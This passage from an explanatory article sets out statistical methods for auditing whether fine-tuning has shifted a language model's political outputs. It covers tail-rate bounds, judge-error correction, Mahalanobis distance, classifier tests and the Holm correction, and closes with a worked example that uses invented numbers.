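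A judge model could make similar mistakes with a historian's quotation from a Nazi speech or a villain's lines in a novel, because it can't distinguish these from endorsements if it is given only the response. The judge should therefore also receive the prompt, and record what the user requested and whether the audited model endorses the view in its own voice. Only unrequested endorsements should count toward the main tail rates.

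The auditor shouldn't discard text written on request, because propaganda works whether or not its author believes it. A separate table can show how often each version complied with such requests and how far it went. If the reference model argues for revolution by discussing historical examples and the new version adds advice on choosing targets, that is a serious change. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" if a user asks, so Anthropic also has to decide which viewpoints to exclude.

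### How many responses are enough

Suppose a model gives no extreme response in $n$ independent tries. Its true tail rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which $n$ clean responses in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Responses, none extreme | Upper bound on the tail rate |
|---|---|
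| 36 | about 8% |
| 62 | 4.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that gives no extreme responses on a test as long as the Political Compass could thus still give one in every 21 responses in general. By the same formula, a model that passes all 36 of The Stochastic Parrot's pairs could still fail 8% of such pairs in general, so passing them all can't confirm a score of 99%.

The difference between 4.8% and 0.1% is large in practice. About 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a service had a million conversations that day, with 10% of them political and one response in each, a tail rate of 4.8% would mean 4,800 extreme responses, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100.

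Repeating a prompt adds less information than writing a new one, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. With $m$ responses to each prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ responses are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Graham and colleagues collected three responses to each of 85 leading prompts, or 255 in total. If the correlation were 0.5, these would be worth about 128, and a clean result would give an upper bound of 2.4% instead of 1.2%.

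An auditor also needs about 2,900 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the tail rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Leading questions reduce that number because they provoke extreme answers more often, but the tail rate they produce is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model misses some extreme responses and flags some harmless ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of extreme responses that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. An auditor can estimate both by having people label a sample. The true share of extreme responses is then

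$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Einwiller and colleagues used this formula for authoritarian answers. Requiring all three judges to agree kept false alarms low but missed most of the authoritarian answers. On 200 answers labelled by people, the TPR was 0.38 and the FPR 0.03. If such judges flag 10% of a model's answers, the corrected figure is

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.03}{0.38 - 0.03} = 0.20$$

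or 20%, twice the observed rate. The correction is sensitive to errors in the TPR. If the true value were 0.28, the result would be 28%. This helps to explain why the study's intervals are so wide. Einwiller and colleagues included this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled answers along with the models' answers.

For rare outputs, false positives are the bigger problem. Suppose 3 of 3,000 responses are extreme. These judges would catch about one of them and wrongly flag about 90 others. People can read the 91 flagged responses and discard the false positives, but they won't find the two that the judges missed. To get an upper bound of 0.1% with a TPR of 0.38, the auditor needs 3,000 / 0.38, or about 7,900 responses. Einwiller and colleagues also had trouble with false positives on realistic requests, where authoritarian text was rare, and fine-tuned a judge to reduce them.

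When an auditor compares two versions, the FPR cancels out. If flagged answers rise from 10% to 17%, the corrected rise is 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 percentage points. This works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and a judge might miss an extreme view in dry academic prose that it would flag in a rant, so people should label a sample from each version.

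Using several judges doesn't remove blind spots that they share, such as a failure to recognise far-right news articles as far right. Agreement between judges can also look more impressive than it is. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness labels, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But the tested models passed about 90% of the time on average. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on

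$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

so 92% is better than chance, but not by as much as it seems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one kind of disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. People should therefore also check some responses that the judges did not flag.

### Distance in any direction

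A model can change a little on several dimensions at once, and a table of separate scores may not show how unusual the combination is. The *Mahalanobis distance* puts the changes together. Let $x$ be the list of the new version's scores and $\mu$ the list of the reference model's average scores. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix, records how much each score varies when the auditor reruns the reference model, and which scores vary together. A change counts for more if the score is normally stable, or if it breaks a usual pattern.

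Suppose economic and social scores have a correlation of 0.8 between runs, so that they usually rise and fall together. A version that is one standard deviation higher on both has a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 2(0.8) + 1}{1 - 0.8^2}} = 1.05$$

If the second version is one standard deviation higher on one score and one lower on the other, the distance is 3.16. A single left-right average might show no change.

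An auditor can also take $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from a survey of voters. A large distance then means that the model has an unusual profile compared with those voters, which an auditor can't detect from the spread of its positions across issues.

The distance is reliable only if $\Sigma$ is estimated well, which requires many more runs than there are dimensions. If a score hardly varies between runs, a trivial change in it produces a large distance, so the auditor should set a minimum for each score's variation. The distance also does not show the direction of a change. A model that has become less extreme can be as far from the reference as one that has become more extreme, so the auditor has to check the separate scores to see which has happened.

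### A classifier for unexpected changes

All these measures cover only subjects the auditor thought of. The auditor can search for others with a classifier. The auditor collects both versions' responses to the same prompts, trains the classifier on some of them to predict which version wrote each response, and tests it on responses to prompts not used in training. If the versions write alike, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test responses, half from each version, an accuracy above 52.6% would be unlikely by chance.

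High accuracy may not reflect a political difference, because a classifier might reach 99% just from one version's shorter sentences. The auditor can first have another model rewrite all the responses in one style, though this could also remove politically important tone. The auditor can also compare the new version with one fine-tuned on neutral text in the same style. If the classifier can distinguish those two as well, style is a less likely explanation.

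The classifier is poor at finding rare changes. If 1% of the new version's responses are very different and the rest are indistinguishable from the reference model's, even a perfect classifier can be right only 50.5% of the time. Detecting such a small advantage would take about 62,000 test responses. Reading the responses that the classifier assigns most confidently to the new version is more useful, because anything strange is likely to be among them. If many of them praise a military government, for example, the auditor can add questions about military rule and measure the change properly.

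### False alarms and severe results

An audit with many measures will produce false alarms. If an auditor runs eleven independent tests and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} = 43\%$$

The *Holm correction* brings this back to 5% or less. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$th one with

$$\frac{0.05}{m - k + 1}$$

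With eleven tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/11 = 0.0045, the next below 0.05/10 = 0.005, and so on. At the first failure, the auditor stops and treats that change and all the remaining ones as unproven.

An auditor doesn't need a statistical test to establish that a severe response exists. If a person confirms that a model has recommended killing a judge, the audit should raise an alarm whatever the averages show, just as low scores elsewhere shouldn't offset a high score for violence. The alarm should start an investigation, not automatically fail the model, because a longer test will find more such responses in any model. The auditor can give the same prompt to the new version and the reference model 100 times each. If the new version recommends killing in nine responses and the reference model in none, the fine-tuning is probably responsible. If both recommend it equally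 often, the problem predates the fine-tuning.

### One model, two reports

Suppose a security company fine-tunes a model on 300 answers about crime prevention. A single-axis audit averages the model's economic and cultural scores, which run from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Fine-tuning moves the average from −0.25 to −0.23. Since repeated runs of the reference model typically differ by 0.03, the auditor reports no meaningful change.

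The fuller audit uses the closed questions and 3,000 open responses from each version. People check every flagged response, and the tail rates count only the cases they confirm. Authoritarianism and certainty are scored from 0 to 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Reference | Fine-tuned | Usual variation between runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic position | −0.30 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.046 |
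| Cultural position | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Authoritarianism | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 | <0.001 |
| Certainty | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Spread across issues | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.046 |
| Hard-left tail rate | 0.17% | 0.13% | – | 1.0 |
| Hard-right tail rate | 0.13% | 0.30% | – | 0.27 |
| Violence tail rate | 0% | 0.03% | – | 1.0 |
| Anti-pluralism tail rate | 0.20% | 1.50% | – | <0.001 |
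| Distance from the reference | – | 6.1 | – | <0.001 |
| Classifier accuracy | – | 58% | – | <0.001 |

The distance combines the first four rows, with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the economic and cultural scores and none between any other pair. If nothing had changed, the distance would exceed 3.1 in 5% of runs.

Seven of the eleven p-values are below 0.05, but only four remain significant after the Holm correction. The fifth smallest, for cultural position, is 0.012, which is above its threshold of 0.05/7 = 0.007. The auditor can therefore report with some confidence that the model has become more authoritarian and more hostile to pluralism, and that it differs from the reference overall. The shifts in economic and cultural position might be noise.

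The anti-pluralism rate rose from 6 responses in 3,000 to 45. The auditor reads the 45 and finds that most recommend postponing elections or banning parties until crime falls. Some blame the left for the crime and others blame the right, so they have little effect on the left-right average. The violence rate of 0.03% is a single response, far too few for a statistical finding. But that response endorses shooting a suspect without trial, so it raises an alarm, and the auditor reruns the prompt on both versions.

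Computing would be a minor part of the cost. Suppose each of the 6,000 responses is 700 tokens long (tokens are the units of text developers charge for) and three judge models read every response. Generating and judging the responses would then take about 17 million tokens, or $85 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Human labour costs much more. If two people each spend three minutes on 300 responses from each version to estimate the judges' error rates, they need 60 hours in total, and checking the flagged responses adds to that. A company that releases small updates every week could run a few hundred prompts on each one and save the full audit for major releases. However, even if a smaller check found no tail responses among 500, the true tail rate could still be as high as 0.6%.
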